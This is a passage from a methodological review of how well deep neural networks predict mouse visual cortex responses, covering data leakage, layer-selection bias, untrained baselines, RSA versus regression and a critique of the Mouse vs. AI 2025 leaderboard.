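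When Austin and colleagues used a penalised model to classify random data, it scored 0.23 on average, where guessing would score 0.5. They also found that the bias disfavours strong penalties, because these pull predictions towards the training average. With 118 images, leaving one out moves the average by less than 1% of that image's distance from it. The effect on the mouse scores is therefore probably small, except for neurons that the network can barely predict. *Brain-Score* and Nayebi and colleagues avoid the problem by computing each correlation within one test set, using one readout, because adding the same constant to every prediction does not change a correlation.

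### Leaks between training and test data

Held-out data are a fair test only if the training data don't contain near-copies of them. The risk is clearest with video, because neighbouring frames look almost identical and neural activity carries over from one moment to the next, especially in calcium imaging, where the fluorescent signal fades slowly. If researchers hold out a random tenth of the frames, about 99% of the held-out frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A readout can then score well by reproducing the neighbour's response.

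Feghhi and colleagues used brain scans of people reading short passages to show how badly random splits can mislead. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage landed in both. Feghhi and colleagues built features that encoded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were close to it in time, without any information about the text. With random splits, these features predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They accounted for 81.5% of the model's score in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

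The model's early and late layers scored best with random splits, but its middle layers scored best when whole passages were kept together. Layer scores from the two splitting methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Leakage between training and test data can therefore not only raise every score slightly but also make the wrong layer score best.

The usual remedy is to hold out long continuous stretches and discard some data at the boundaries. *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for predicting brain activity, compared these options on scans of people listening to stories. Random splits gave much higher scores than continuous blocks, and trimming the edges of the blocks lowered the scores further. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends gaps longer than the time over which the signal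 and the noise stay correlated. Because some filters spread information across time, it also advises applying them to the training and test data separately.

Leakage may not explain all of the drop in score from random splits to blocks. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of neural recordings, alternates five-minute blocks for training and testing, with 20-second gaps between them. Longer blocks leak less, but they also make prediction harder, perhaps because the probe shifts in the tissue and the software starts to mistake one neuron for another. A blocked score can therefore underestimate how well the network matches the neurons.

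This problem mostly doesn't affect the 118 photographs, because the mice saw them in random order and researchers average the responses to 50 showings of each one. The training and test sets still have to contain different photographs. If showings of the same photograph were in both, the readout would be tested on images it was fitted to, and even meaningless features could score well.

### Choosing the penalty and the layer

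Researchers can also leak information from the test set through their own choices. Suppose they try ten penalties, compute the test score for each and report the best. That score is partly luck, because the penalty that scored best did so partly by happening to suit those test images. When they apply the same penalty to new images, the score falls.

Nested cross-validation prevents this. Researchers split the training images again, choose the penalty on these inner splits, and use the test images once, at the end. Feghhi and colleagues do this for all their datasets. Conwell and colleagues and Nayebi and colleagues avoid the issue more simply by fixing the penalty or the number of components in advance, although the fixed value may suit some networks better than others.

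Choosing the layer is a bigger risk, because it is a standard part of the procedure. Both mouse pipelines report the highest score over all layers. Suppose a network has 20 layers that all have a true score of 0.140, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard error of 0.005. The highest of 20 such errors is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the expected score of the best layer is

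0.140 + 1.87 × 0.005 ≈ 0.149

Picking the layer with the highest score overstates how well any layer predicts, and the overstatement grows with the number of layers. If all its layers were equally good, a network with five layers would score about 0.146 and one with 100 layers about 0.153. Conwell and colleagues found a small positive correlation of 0.19 between a network's number of layers and its score. Picking the best layer would push this correlation upward even if depth had no effect on how well the layers predict.

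The real bonus is smaller than in this calculation, because a network's layers resemble one another and researchers score them on the same neurons and images, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. But even a bonus of 0.009 would be about a tenth of the gap between the best and worst ImageNet-trained networks in that survey, which scored 0.209 and 0.121. It could easily reorder networks next to each other in the ranking.

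As with the penalty, the solution is to choose the layer on different images from the ones used to compute the score. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) work with monkey recordings and pick each network's best layer on a validation set before they compute the final score. They use held-out images in the same way to choose how large the pictures should appear to the network.

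In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks with scans of people viewing 62 images of objects. They fitted a weighted combination of all the layers instead of picking one. This adds more weights to fit, so it needs held-out data just as much as choosing a layer does.

### New images, new neurons and new animals

The standard procedure holds out only images, so a good score is evidence that the network will predict the same neurons' responses to more images of the same kind. Predictions can get much worse on images with a different contrast or colour balance.

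Testing on new neurons needs a different split. Each new neuron needs its own weights, but the choice of layer, penalty and network can carry over. Researchers could make these choices on half of the neurons, then fit new readouts for the other half and check whether the same network still scores highest. If both halves come from the same mice, this shows little about other mice, so testing that requires making the choices on some animals and computing the score on others. Storrs and colleagues test on new images and new people at once, so that tailoring a fit to the original images or people doesn't raise the score. *BrainWideBench* treats transfer to other animals as a separate test.

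The same distinction applies to error bars. Neurons from one mouse are not independent samples of mouse visual cortex, because they share that mouse's wiring, its alertness on the day and the quality of the recording. Suppose researchers record 500 neurons in each of three mice. Scores vary between neurons of the same mouse with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the mice's true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. Treating all 1,500 neurons as independent gives a standard error of 0.004. The correct value is

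√(0.03²/3 + 0.15²/1500) ≈ 0.018

This is more than four times as large. Recording ten times as many neurons from the same three mice would reduce it only to 0.017, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having so few mice.

Nayebi and colleagues calculate their error bars across 1,731 units, which came from five to eight mice per area. The bars show how precisely they measured the typical unit in these mice, but are probably too narrow to show the uncertainty for mice in general. Every neuron also responded to the same 118 photographs, so an unusual set of photographs would affect all the scores. Repeating the random split ten times doesn't fix this, because every split uses the same photographs.

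Comparing two networks is easier than estimating one network's score, because both are tested on the same mice and a poor recording usually lowers both scores. Researchers can check whether the same network scores higher in every mouse. With only three mice, such agreement is weak evidence, because if the two networks were equally good, the same one would still score higher in all three a quarter of the time by chance. With eight mice, the probability of full agreement by chance falls to 1 in 128.

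## Comparing trained, untrained and differently trained networks

A score for a single network is hard to interpret, so researchers compare networks that differ in one respect. The simplest comparison is between a trained network and the same network with its initial random weights. If training gives a network features that mouse cortex also has, the trained version should predict the neurons' responses better.

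### The untrained control

Storrs and colleagues distinguish three reasons a network might match a brain area: its architecture, its training, and the fitting of weights to the brain data. Scoring an untrained version of the network with the same readout keeps the architecture and the fitting the same, so any difference in score must come from training. In their comparison with scans of human inferior temporal cortex, trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting the weights then improved the match by 124%. After training and fitting, all nine architectures did equally well.

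In the first comparison in mice, by contrast, Cadena and colleagues found that VGG16 predicted visual cortex responses about equally well with trained and random weights. Their model also corrected for eye movements and running speed, so ignoring the animal's behaviour is unlikely to explain the tie. They suggested training networks on behaviours that matter to mice instead of on object recognition.

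Conwell and colleagues checked whether this was true of networks in general. They took 91 architectures from two public collections and scored a trained and an untrained version of each on the same neurons. The untrained version matched or beat the trained one in 17 of the 91 architectures under regression and in none under representational similarity analysis (RSA). On average, trained networks scored higher by 0.81 standard deviations under regression and 2.36 under RSA.

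The 17 exceptions include VGG16 and the three other VGG networks, AlexNet, three DenseNets and almost all of the "normalization-free" networks. So Cadena and colleagues' result held up, but they had tested a network from a family in which training makes no difference. With most other architectures, they would have found that training helps.

Architecture also affects how well an untrained network predicts visual cortex. The gap between trained and untrained versions was largest for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which are not convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so even with random weights its units respond to local patterns wherever they occur. A transformer has to learn much of this. Conwell and colleagues therefore attribute the success of some untrained networks to convolution rather than to random features in general.

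### Hand-built baselines

The results for simpler models support this. Conwell and colleagues fitted the same kind of readout to three sets of features that involve no neural network:

- Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes of a given orientation and width and are a standard model of V1 neurons, scored 0.07.
- Gist descriptors, which summarise the output of those filters with principal components, scored 0.06.
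- Random Fourier features, which are random wave-shaped functions of the image, scored −0.014. This was the best of 600 attempts, each with 4,096 features.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.184, and one trained without labels scored 0.182. The Gabor filters reached about 38% of the label-trained network's score. The random Fourier features failed completely, even though the regression used as many of them as network features, so having thousands of random features isn't enough for a good score.

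The Gabor filters averaged 0.07, with one large exception. In layer 6 of V1, its deepest layer, they scored 0.165, which the *Appendix for Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy* describes as competitive with both trained and untrained networks. Conwell and colleagues also used a fairly small bank of filters and planned to try a larger one. Their result is therefore a weak baseline, and a better hand-built model might score closer to the networks.

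Recent work on other species gives some reason to expect this. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared networks with scans of human V1 from two datasets. Under ridge regression, a baseline of just two maps per image, one of brightness and one of local contrast, beat every network in both datasets. The networks were small, though, and reached only 10–15% of a conservative estimate of the noise ceiling in the larger dataset. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026) likewise argues that hand-built models can still match V1 better than deep networks do. The three baselines in the mouse survey did not include brightness and contrast, which would be easy to add.

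### Shallow networks trained without labels

Nayebi and colleagues trained their best network, the shallow one that learned from small images without labels, by contrastive self-supervision. Here, the computer makes several altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. The network learns to produce similar outputs for versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

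They trained many architectures in several ways. Three of them, called StreamNets, build on the first four layers of AlexNet, with extra connections and one, two or six parallel streams. The table gives noise-corrected scores on the Neuropixels data for some of the networks. "Contrastive" refers to one method, instance recognition, which they applied to every architecture in the table.

| Architecture | Image size in pixels | Untrained | Trained on labels | Contrastive |
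| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 64 | – | 37.28% | 41.33% |
| StreamNet, one stream | 64 | 32.76% | 36.21% | 38.01% |
| StreamNet, two streams | 64 | 33.58% | 36.07% | 40.07% |
| StreamNet, six streams | 64 | 33.74% | 36.64% | 37.67% |
| ResNet-101 | 64 | – | 38.15% | 39.94% |
| MouseNet | 64 | – | 31.05% | 35.96% |
| VGG16 | 64 | – | 33.19% | 37.78% |
| VGG16 | 224 | – | 26.03% | – |

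Contrastive training produced higher scores than training on labels for every architecture trained both ways. Training on labels added between 2.5 and 3.5 points to the three StreamNets, while instance recognition added between 3.9 and 6.5. The altered images alone don't explain the difference, because using them in training with labels did not raise the scores.

Whether training raises the score depends on the type of training. When Nayebi and colleagues trained the three StreamNets to estimate depth, two scored slightly lower than they had with random weights.

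The table also breaks down the improvement over the original VGG16. Reducing the image size raised the score by 7.2 points, switching to contrastive training added 4.6, and replacing VGG16 with AlexNet added 3.6. Almost half of the total gain therefore came from giving the network images closer to what a mouse can see, although predictivity fell again at the lowest resolutions. The shares attributed to training and architecture would change a little if the steps came in a different order.

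Conwell and colleagues had also tested smaller images, at 112 and 64 pixels, and found no change in how 12 networks compared with one another. But they shrank the images when scoring the networks, without retraining them, so the two results are compatible.

The evidence favoring shallow networks is weaker than the evidence favoring small images. ResNet-101, which has about 100 layers, scored only 1.4 points below AlexNet when trained contrastively, and it scored higher than AlexNet when trained with labels. The data are good evidence that a model of mouse cortex doesn't need many layers, but they don't show that extra layers lower the score much. Copying the anatomy in more detail didn't help. MouseNet trained with labels scored lower than any of the untrained StreamNets.

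### How much of the best score needs no training

The untrained StreamNets scored between 32.76% and 33.74%, and the best network scored 41.33%. Dividing one by the other gives

32.76 / 41.33 = 0.79 and 33.74 / 41.33 = 0.82

An untrained network can reach about four fifths of the best score. That figure compares slightly different architectures. When each untrained StreamNet is compared with its own contrastively trained version, the share is 84–90%. On the calcium imaging data, where all the scores are closer together, the untrained StreamNets reached 91–93% of the best score of 31.60%.

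On the Neuropixels data, an untrained network explains about 63–67% as much variance as the best network, so training accounts for roughly a third of the variance the best network explains.

The calculation only gives a baseline for judging a trained network's score. It doesn't show that the trained network still uses the features it started with, because training changes them, and the new features may predict the same part of a neuron's response in a different way. An untrained StreamNet already reaches 71–73% of inter-animal consistency, while the original VGG16 reaches 56% after training. A score of 70% is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything the mouse has also learned.

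The remaining gap between trained and untrained networks is still informative, because it comes from training with the architecture held fixed and is fairly consistent across the three StreamNets and several contrastive methods. But an untrained network already reaches most of the best score, which leaves only about eight points for comparing theories of what the mouse has learned.

### Does the best model also transfer better?

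Nayebi and colleagues then asked why contrastive training should produce a better match. Neither recognising a thousand human categories nor matching altered photographs is obviously useful to a mouse. They proposed that contrastive training yields general-purpose features, which an animal could reuse for many tasks.

To test this, they built a simulated rodent that moves through a maze and collects rewards. Its visual system was the first four layers of AlexNet, which they trained on ImageNet and then froze, so only the rest of the agent learned the task. The agent earned an average reward of 297 per episode with the contrastive visual system, about 13% more than the 262 it earned with the system trained on labels. The standard error was about 6 in both cases.

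They also tested transfer in the other direction. They trained one visual system contrastively on images from the maze and another directly on earning rewards there, then used both to judge the category, position, size and pose of objects and to classify textures. The contrastive system transferred better to these new tasks. It also predicted the responses of mouse neurons better than the reward-trained system did, just as the contrastive ImageNet system had outpredicted the one trained on labels.

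The transfer results suggest why a mouse might benefit from contrastively trained features, which a predictivity score alone cannot show. Because the transfer tests use no neural data, they also make it less likely that the best network scored highest only because of a quirk of the regression. However, the argument depends on two pairs of networks, and contrastive training could improve transfer and predictivity for unrelated reasons. The experiment also had no agent with an untrained visual system, so it is unclear how much of the reward depended on visual training.

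Agents that earned more reward in the maze did not generally have visual systems that predicted neurons better. The agent whose visual system had trained on maze rewards earned the most, 462, but its visual system predicted neurons worst of the four. The contrastive ImageNet system predicted them best, and its agent earned only 297. The comparison of rewards isn't quite fair, because two of the systems had trained on the maze itself, but it does show that being good at a mouse-like task is not enough for a high neural score. Nayebi and colleagues suspect that the simulated images were too unrealistic.

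In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that mice learn without labels. They recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in mice learning visual tasks and in other mice that saw the same images without rewards. Most of the changes in visual cortex appeared in both groups, so the rewards could not have caused them. This supports the idea that much of the learning in mouse visual cortex is unsupervised, but it doesn't favor contrastive learning over other unsupervised methods.

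### Regression and RSA rank networks differently

Conwell and colleagues scored every network with both regression and RSA, so they could check whether the two methods rank the networks similarly. The rank correlation was 0.56 with the untrained networks included and 0.59 without them, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two rankings are broadly similar but often differ on which of two networks is better.

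One reason is that regression can reweight a network's features, while RSA uses them in the proportions found in the network. Suppose the neurons in an area respond only to orientation, and a network has one unit for orientation and nine for brightness. Each unit's activation is 0 or 1. The images are four bars, one for each combination of orientation (vertical or horizontal) and brightness (bright or dark).

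A linear readout can put all its weight on the orientation unit and predict the neurons perfectly. RSA compares distances between pairs of images instead:

| Pair of images | Squared distance in cortex | Squared distance in network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same orientation, different brightness (2 pairs) | 0 | 9 |
| Different orientation, same brightness (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 1 | 10 |

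The correlation between the two columns, over all six pairs, is −0.41, so the same network gets a perfect score from regression and a negative one from RSA. Storrs and colleagues describe such a network as having the right features in the wrong proportions. This mismatch may explain why untrained networks did well under regression in 17 cases and never under RSA. Random weights can produce useful features, but there is no reason for the features' proportions to match those in the cortex.

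The choice of method also changes which training task looks most mouse-like. Conwell and colleagues used Taskonomy, a set of networks that share one architecture but are each trained on a different one of 24 tasks. The tasks fall into groups such as "2D" (for example, filling in a missing part of an image) and "semantic" (for example, recognising objects). The 2D segmentation task, which divides an image into regions, ranked first or second under both methods. The 2D tasks did best under regression, but the other 2D tasks dropped to the bottom under RSA, while object classification and semantic segmentation ranked near the top.

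Conwell and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may represent simple features while the population as a whole is organised around meaningful regions and objects. Because the three best tasks under RSA had also done well in earlier work on training agents to navigate, they raise the possibility that the population code serves navigation. They may be right, but the example above shows that the ranking can change without any such division of labour in the brain. The differences are also small. Under regression, all the Taskonomy networks scored between 0.126 and 0.190, and the same tasks did well in every area of the cortex.

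*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used 23 of the Taskonomy networks, each with a fitted readout, to predict single neurons in monkey V4, and found that networks trained on semantic tasks predicted them best. So fitting a readout doesn't by itself explain why 2D tasks from the same set do best in mice.

RSA is not always the stricter test for untrained networks. In Leutenegger's study of human V1, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one under ridge regression in both datasets, and in all eight people in the larger one. RSA gave mixed results. Of 28 versions of the analysis in the smaller dataset, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive.

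The disagreement depended on whether the analysis removed each measurement point's average response. If the average is kept, the comparison depends heavily on how strongly each image drives V1 overall, which mostly reflects the image's contrast. The untrained network's distances depend on this overall strength more than the trained network's, which makes the untrained network look more similar to V1. In the larger dataset, keeping the averages gave the untrained network an advantage of 0.116 in all eight people, and removing the effect of overall strength changed this to −0.009. A trained network can therefore score higher or lower than its untrained version because of a preprocessing step unrelated to learning.

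### Accuracy on ImageNet

In monkey studies, researchers could find better models simply by choosing the networks that recognised objects most accurately. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and predictivity in IT, although the correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

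Linsley and colleagues found that this relationship had reversed, and more accurate networks had become worse at predicting IT neurons. They saw this in three sets of recordings on the *Brain-Score* website and in new recordings from two monkeys, on which they scored 135 networks. For example, a network with 84.9% accuracy did no better than one with 74.3%. Transformers, self-supervised training and larger training sets did not change this. The new recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, but each image appeared at many positions, so the researchers could map which parts of it drove the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces and other objects, while the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

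A change in training partly reversed the decline. Six networks were trained to recognise objects while also relying on the parts of each image that people consider important, and they predicted IT neurons better than any of the other networks. This suggests that the decline comes more from the features a network learns than from its architecture.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Among the hundreds of networks they tested, a very accurate model from 2023 matched IT no better than a small one from 2019. Differences in size, architecture or training data did not explain which of the most accurate networks matched IT better.

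The networks in *Brain-Score* and public model collections differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to know what caused the decline. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) avoided this problem by training more than 600 models under controlled conditions. As the models and training sets grew, their match with the brain improved and then levelled off, while their match with human behaviour kept improving. Because the match with the brain did not fall, some of the decline in the public collections may come from other changes in how engineers build and train newer networks. In either case, making networks larger and more accurate has stopped producing better models of monkey visual cortex.

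In mice, neural scores did not rise with accuracy even among less accurate networks. Conwell and colleagues' survey found no relationship between the two, but on its own this could mean that they had tested mostly modern networks, beyond the point where the relationship breaks down in monkeys. Nayebi and colleagues found no relationship either, and their networks ranged from 7% to 72% accuracy, with nearly all below 70%, where the monkey results would lead one to expect a clear rise. VGG16 with large images had the highest accuracy, 71.59%, and the lowest neural score, while the best model of the mouse had an accuracy of only 16.09%. Shi, Tripp and colleagues similarly report in *CNN MouseNet* that beyond a certain point, better task performance no longer makes a network more similar to mouse cortex.

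The effect of training also differs between species. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) identified features shared by many untrained networks and features shared by 162 trained ones. The untrained features predicted people's similarity judgments with an accuracy of 0.352, barely above chance (0.333), while the trained features reached 0.438. The untrained features also explained activity in monkey IT significantly less well. These measures aren't the same as the mouse scores, but untrained networks clearly fall much further behind trained ones in tests of primate object vision than they do in mouse.

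### Mouse models since 2023

Nayebi and colleagues' network is still a strong candidate for the best frozen model of mouse visual cortex. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues describe a contrastive AlexNet trained on 64-pixel images as state of the art and use it as the starting point for their simulations.

By contrast, Qazi, Jalil and Iqbal (2026), in *Mice to Machines*, report a "striking resemblance" between mouse visual cortex and high-performing object classifiers, both for single cells and for whole populations. Adding a layer inspired by the activity of excitatory and inhibitory neurons increased the resemblance and made the classifiers more robust to changes in the images. Because untrained networks also score well on mouse data, such a resemblance is evidence of a benefit from learning to classify objects only to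 the extent that it exceeds what the same network achieves with random weights.

Much of the effort to predict mouse neurons has moved to digital twins, which are models trained on neural data. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* gives the small benefit of pretrained weights as one reason for the change, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* states that these models are overtaking those trained on tasks. *OmniMouse* (2026) studies how they improve with scale, using 150 billion "neural tokens", or small units of recorded data. Digital twins can't show which tasks lead a network to resemble the mouse, however well they predict its neurons.

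For frozen networks, restricting the readout may better separate the effects of training from those of architecture. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that networks with the same architecture and training images tend to get similar scores in monkeys, even when their training methods differ. The study therefore limited how many units each readout could use. In V2, networks differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units could explain, and adding more units helped all of them by about the same amount. A readout with thousands of units can hide such differences because it can predict well by combining many weakly related features. Applying the same limit to the mouse data would show whether the untrained StreamNets need many more units than the contrastive ones to reach their 33%.

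## Reading a leaderboard: the neural alignment track of Mouse vs. AI 2025

Mouse vs. AI, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested agents that had learned a task mice also perform. Schneider and colleagues ranked the agents separately by how well they coped with altered scenery and by neural predictivity, meaning how well their visual layers predicted activity in mouse visual cortex. The winning team published ten of its neural predictivity scores, so readers can check how much a lead on this leaderboard means.

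### One task for mice and agents

The task is to reach a grey object in a virtual landscape within five seconds. The object appears up to 30 degrees to the left or right and is hard to pick out because it is about as bright as the trees, shrubs and moving shadows around it. The mouse's head is held still while it runs on a floating ball in front of three screens, and it earns water for reaching the object. Mice need about 13 sessions to learn the task, and expert mice usually succeed on more than 70% of trials.

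At each step, an agent receives a greyscale frame of 86 by 155 pixels and outputs three numbers, which control moving forwards or backwards, moving sideways, and turning. It gains 20 points for reaching the object and loses one point for each step that doesn't reach it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights so that it earns more points.

Entrants could train their agents in normal scenery and in fog. For the robustness ranking, the organisers tested each agent in both conditions and three hidden ones, then averaged its mean success rate with its lowest success rate in any condition.

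To qualify for the neural ranking, an agent had to succeed on more than half of its trials at the maximum distance, and entrants could not use neural data to train or modify it. Schneider and colleagues require agents to learn only the navigation task, but the competition's *Submission Guide* allows pretrained models, so an entrant could apparently start from a network trained on photographs. A high score for such an agent would not show that foraging had produced the useful features.

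The organisers used two-photon imaging to record neurons in the upper layers of V1 and several higher visual areas while three expert mice foraged. Entrants received about three minutes of data, covering 19,746 neurons, to compare their candidates. The organisers held back nine sessions, with about 178 minutes of data from more than 50,000 neurons in up to eight areas.

Software inferred spikes from the fluorescence, and the organisers counted them in bins of 100 milliseconds. They paired each bin with the frame the mouse saw 60 milliseconds earlier. A typical session yields about 12,000 pairs of frames and responses per neuron, compared with 118 photographs in the Allen data. But each response is a single measurement, while the Allen responses are averages over 50 showings.

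### How the organisers calculate the score

The organisers replay the mouse's frames through the frozen agent and collect the activations of every layer. They reduce each layer l to its first k principal components, M̃, and fit a linear regression to the neural responses, N:

N̂ = W M̃ + b

The layer's score is the mean correlation over all n neurons, and the agent's score is that of its best layer:

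ρ(l) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(N̂ᵢ, Nᵢ)

Score = max ρ(l)

Choosing the best layer slightly favours deeper networks. The formula includes no noise correction, and Schneider and colleagues do not give the value of k.

They also don't say which frames they use to fit the readout and which to test it. A figure caption mentions "held-out neurons", but this can't be literally true, because each neuron needs its own fitted weights. According to the Mouse vs. AI website, the final evaluation uses a held-out set of stimulus-response pairs. This probably means the organisers test the readout on new frames, but it could just mean that entrants never see the data.

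The difference matters because a readout can overfit data that the entrants have never seen. If the organisers fitted and tested it on the same T frames, k meaningless features would reach a correlation of about √(k/T) with each neuron. With 100 components and 12,000 frames, that is

√(100 / 12,000) ≈ 0.09

The winning score was 0.1517, so meaningless features could have reached 60% of it. In video, neighbouring frames and responses are similar, which would raise that percentage.

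Randomly splitting the frames into training and test sets would leak information between them, as with other video recordings, even if no frame appeared in both. The leak would be especially direct here because the microscope scanned the tissue only 6–8 times a second, so neighbouring 100-millisecond bins partly reflect the same measurement.

The winning team's paper, *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026), instead describes the metric as R², the coefficient of determination, calculated from ridge regression. A score of 0.1517 means that the network explains about 2% of a typical neuron's variance if the score is a correlation, or about 15% if it is R². The organisers' definition is the better guide because they calculated the official scores.

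### Ten scores from the winning team

Pham and colleagues won both rankings, with a different network for each. Their robustness network has 1.4 million parameters, two convolutional layers, and a module that learns which features to let through. It rescales its input using running averages. It scored 95.4%, the average of its mean success rate (96.8%) and its lowest success rate (94.0%).

The network used for the neural ranking had 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million parameters. The reported scores cover nine checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and one small network.

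| Network | Training steps | Neural score | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 1,139,998 | 0.1517 | 1 |
| Large | 199,996 | 0.1507 | 2 |
| Large | 219,977 | 0.1497 | 3 |
| Large | 319,976 | 0.1496 | 4 |
| Large | 79,998 | 0.1495 | 5 |
| Large | 199,994 | 0.1470 | 6 |
| Large | 375,323 | 0.1470 | 6 |
| Large | 519,976 | 0.1470 | 6 |
| Large | 59,975 | 0.1467 | 11 |
| Small | 500,027 | 0.1451 | 13 |

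The best large network scores 0.0066 higher than the small one, which reaches 96% of the winning score with about a thirteenth of the parameters. The large network's checkpoints differ from each other by up to 0.0050. Two checkpoints with the same design, each trained for almost exactly 200,000 steps, scored 0.1507 and 0.1470. That difference of 0.0037 is more than half of the gap between the large and small networks.

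The 0.0066 gap also compares the best of nine large networks with a single small one. The nine have a mean score of 0.1488 and a standard deviation of 0.0019. If their scores differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score 0.0028 above the mean, and it actually scored 0.0029 above. The difference between the large networks' mean and the small network's score, 0.0037, is therefore a fairer estimate of the large networks' advantage.

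Size may still matter, since all nine large checkpoints scored higher than the small network. But if size made no difference and the ten scores were independent, the small network would come last by chance one time in ten. The scores may not be fully independent, because checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other.

The team could settle this by scoring five independently trained networks of each size, since the Mouse vs. AI training script trains each network five times by default. If size made no difference, the probability that every large network would outscore every small one would be 1 in 252.

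Pham and colleagues' table does not support their further conclusion that around 200,000 steps is the best amount of training. The longest training produced the highest score, and two networks trained for 200,000 steps finished far apart. The differences in score look more like random variation than an effect of training time.

Their largest claim is that the network's representations "closely mirror biological visual processing". They attribute the larger network's advantage over the small one to its capacity to learn a hierarchy of features, from edges to objects. But the two networks also differ in depth, gating and training time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity. The main text also does not identify which layer of the large network scored best. If it was an early one, the layers above it contributed nothing directly to the score, and the result would be weak evidence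 about a hierarchy. In Nayebi and colleagues' passive recordings, the best model of mouse cortex was a shallow network.

### Missing baselines and an unknown ceiling

A score of 0.15 could be close to the best possible or well below it, and it could be far above an untrained network's score or only slightly above. Schneider and colleagues report no neural score for an untrained network, raw pixels or any of the baseline agents they provide to entrants.

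In the passive Neuropixels data, untrained networks reached about four fifths of the best score. If the same were true here, an untrained network would score about 0.12, and training would account for only the remaining 0.03 of the best score. The large network's lead of 0.0066 would then be about a fifth of that range. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the same proportion holds for foraging mice. Entrants cannot easily find out from the ranking, because an untrained agent would fail the requirement to reach the object on half of its trials, so the organisers would have to score one themselves.

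A raw-pixel baseline is especially important here because what the mouse sees depends on what it is doing. The object looks larger as the mouse approaches it, while the mouse may also be expecting water or starting to lick. A readout could therefore predict some activity related to movement or arousal from the object's apparent size, even if the network and the cortex processed the object differently. A simple control would be to fit the same readout using only the object's apparent size, the time since the trial began and the mouse's running speed.

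The ceiling is harder to estimate. The usual noise ceiling requires showing the same images repeatedly, but here the mouse steers, so it rarely if ever sees the same sequence twice. Inter-animal consistency can't be used either, because each mouse sees different frames.

The Allen data give a rough range for the ceiling. A perfect model would correlate at about 0.37 with a neuron's response to a single showing if the neuron just passed Conwell and colleagues' reliability filter, and at about 0.09 if it just passed Nayebi and colleagues' more lenient one. The foraging responses come from shorter windows and busier animals, so their ceiling could be different. If it averaged 0.2, the winning network would have reached 76% of it, and if it averaged 0.4, only 38%.

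The choice of neurons also affects the ceiling. The organisers kept neurons whose spikes the software could infer consistently from the fluorescence. This filter selects for clean recordings, but a cleanly recorded neuron may respond to running and barely at all to the scene.

The agent's input lowers the score in another way. The agent receives frames from only the centre screen, while the mouse has three screens that together cover 200 degrees. The organisers imaged the right side of the brain, which mainly processes the left side of the visual field, so some of the recorded neurons probably respond to things on the left screen. The organisers also tracked the mouse's eye movements, but the score doesn't account for them.

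A digital twin trained on the same recordings would give a lower bound on the ceiling, because the ceiling must be at least as high as the twin's score on held-out frames. Schneider and colleagues mention that they have trained such models on this dataset, but they give no scores. Replaying one recorded run to the same mouse many times would provide the repeats, but the mouse would be watching the scene instead of steering through it.

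*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging claims that a model is brain-like against the limit set by biological measurements, for both behaviour and internal representations. By that standard, nobody can yet say whether the winning network closely matches mouse vision, because nobody has published the limit for comparison.

The number of attempts matters too. Pham and colleagues' table goes down to position 13, with three positions missing, so at least 13 entries competed and ten of them came from one team. That team saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps, so a run of 1.14 million steps produces 57 candidates. The more of these a team scores on the leaderboard, the more luck contributes to its best result. According to the *Submission Guide*, the final ranking will use a private test set, which would reduce this problem, but Pham and colleagues' table does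 not distinguish that ranking from the public one. The missing baselines could come from the organisers' planned summary paper or from Yuchen Hou's talk on the winners and an analysis of the models, which is listed in the Mouse vs. AI workshop programme.

### Advantages over passive viewing

Despite these gaps, the design fixes several weaknesses of the earlier mouse studies. The agent learns a task the mouse also performs, instead of sorting photographs into human categories, and the organisers show the agent the same frames the mouse saw. They also record neurons while the mouse is using its vision.

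The hidden recordings are another improvement because entrants can't fit anything to them. Entrants have only three minutes of neural data, whereas researchers using the Allen data can adjust their networks and methods until the score on a familiar set of 118 photographs goes up. But the hidden recordings come from the same three mice as the public ones, so they test predictions for new periods of time, not for new animals.

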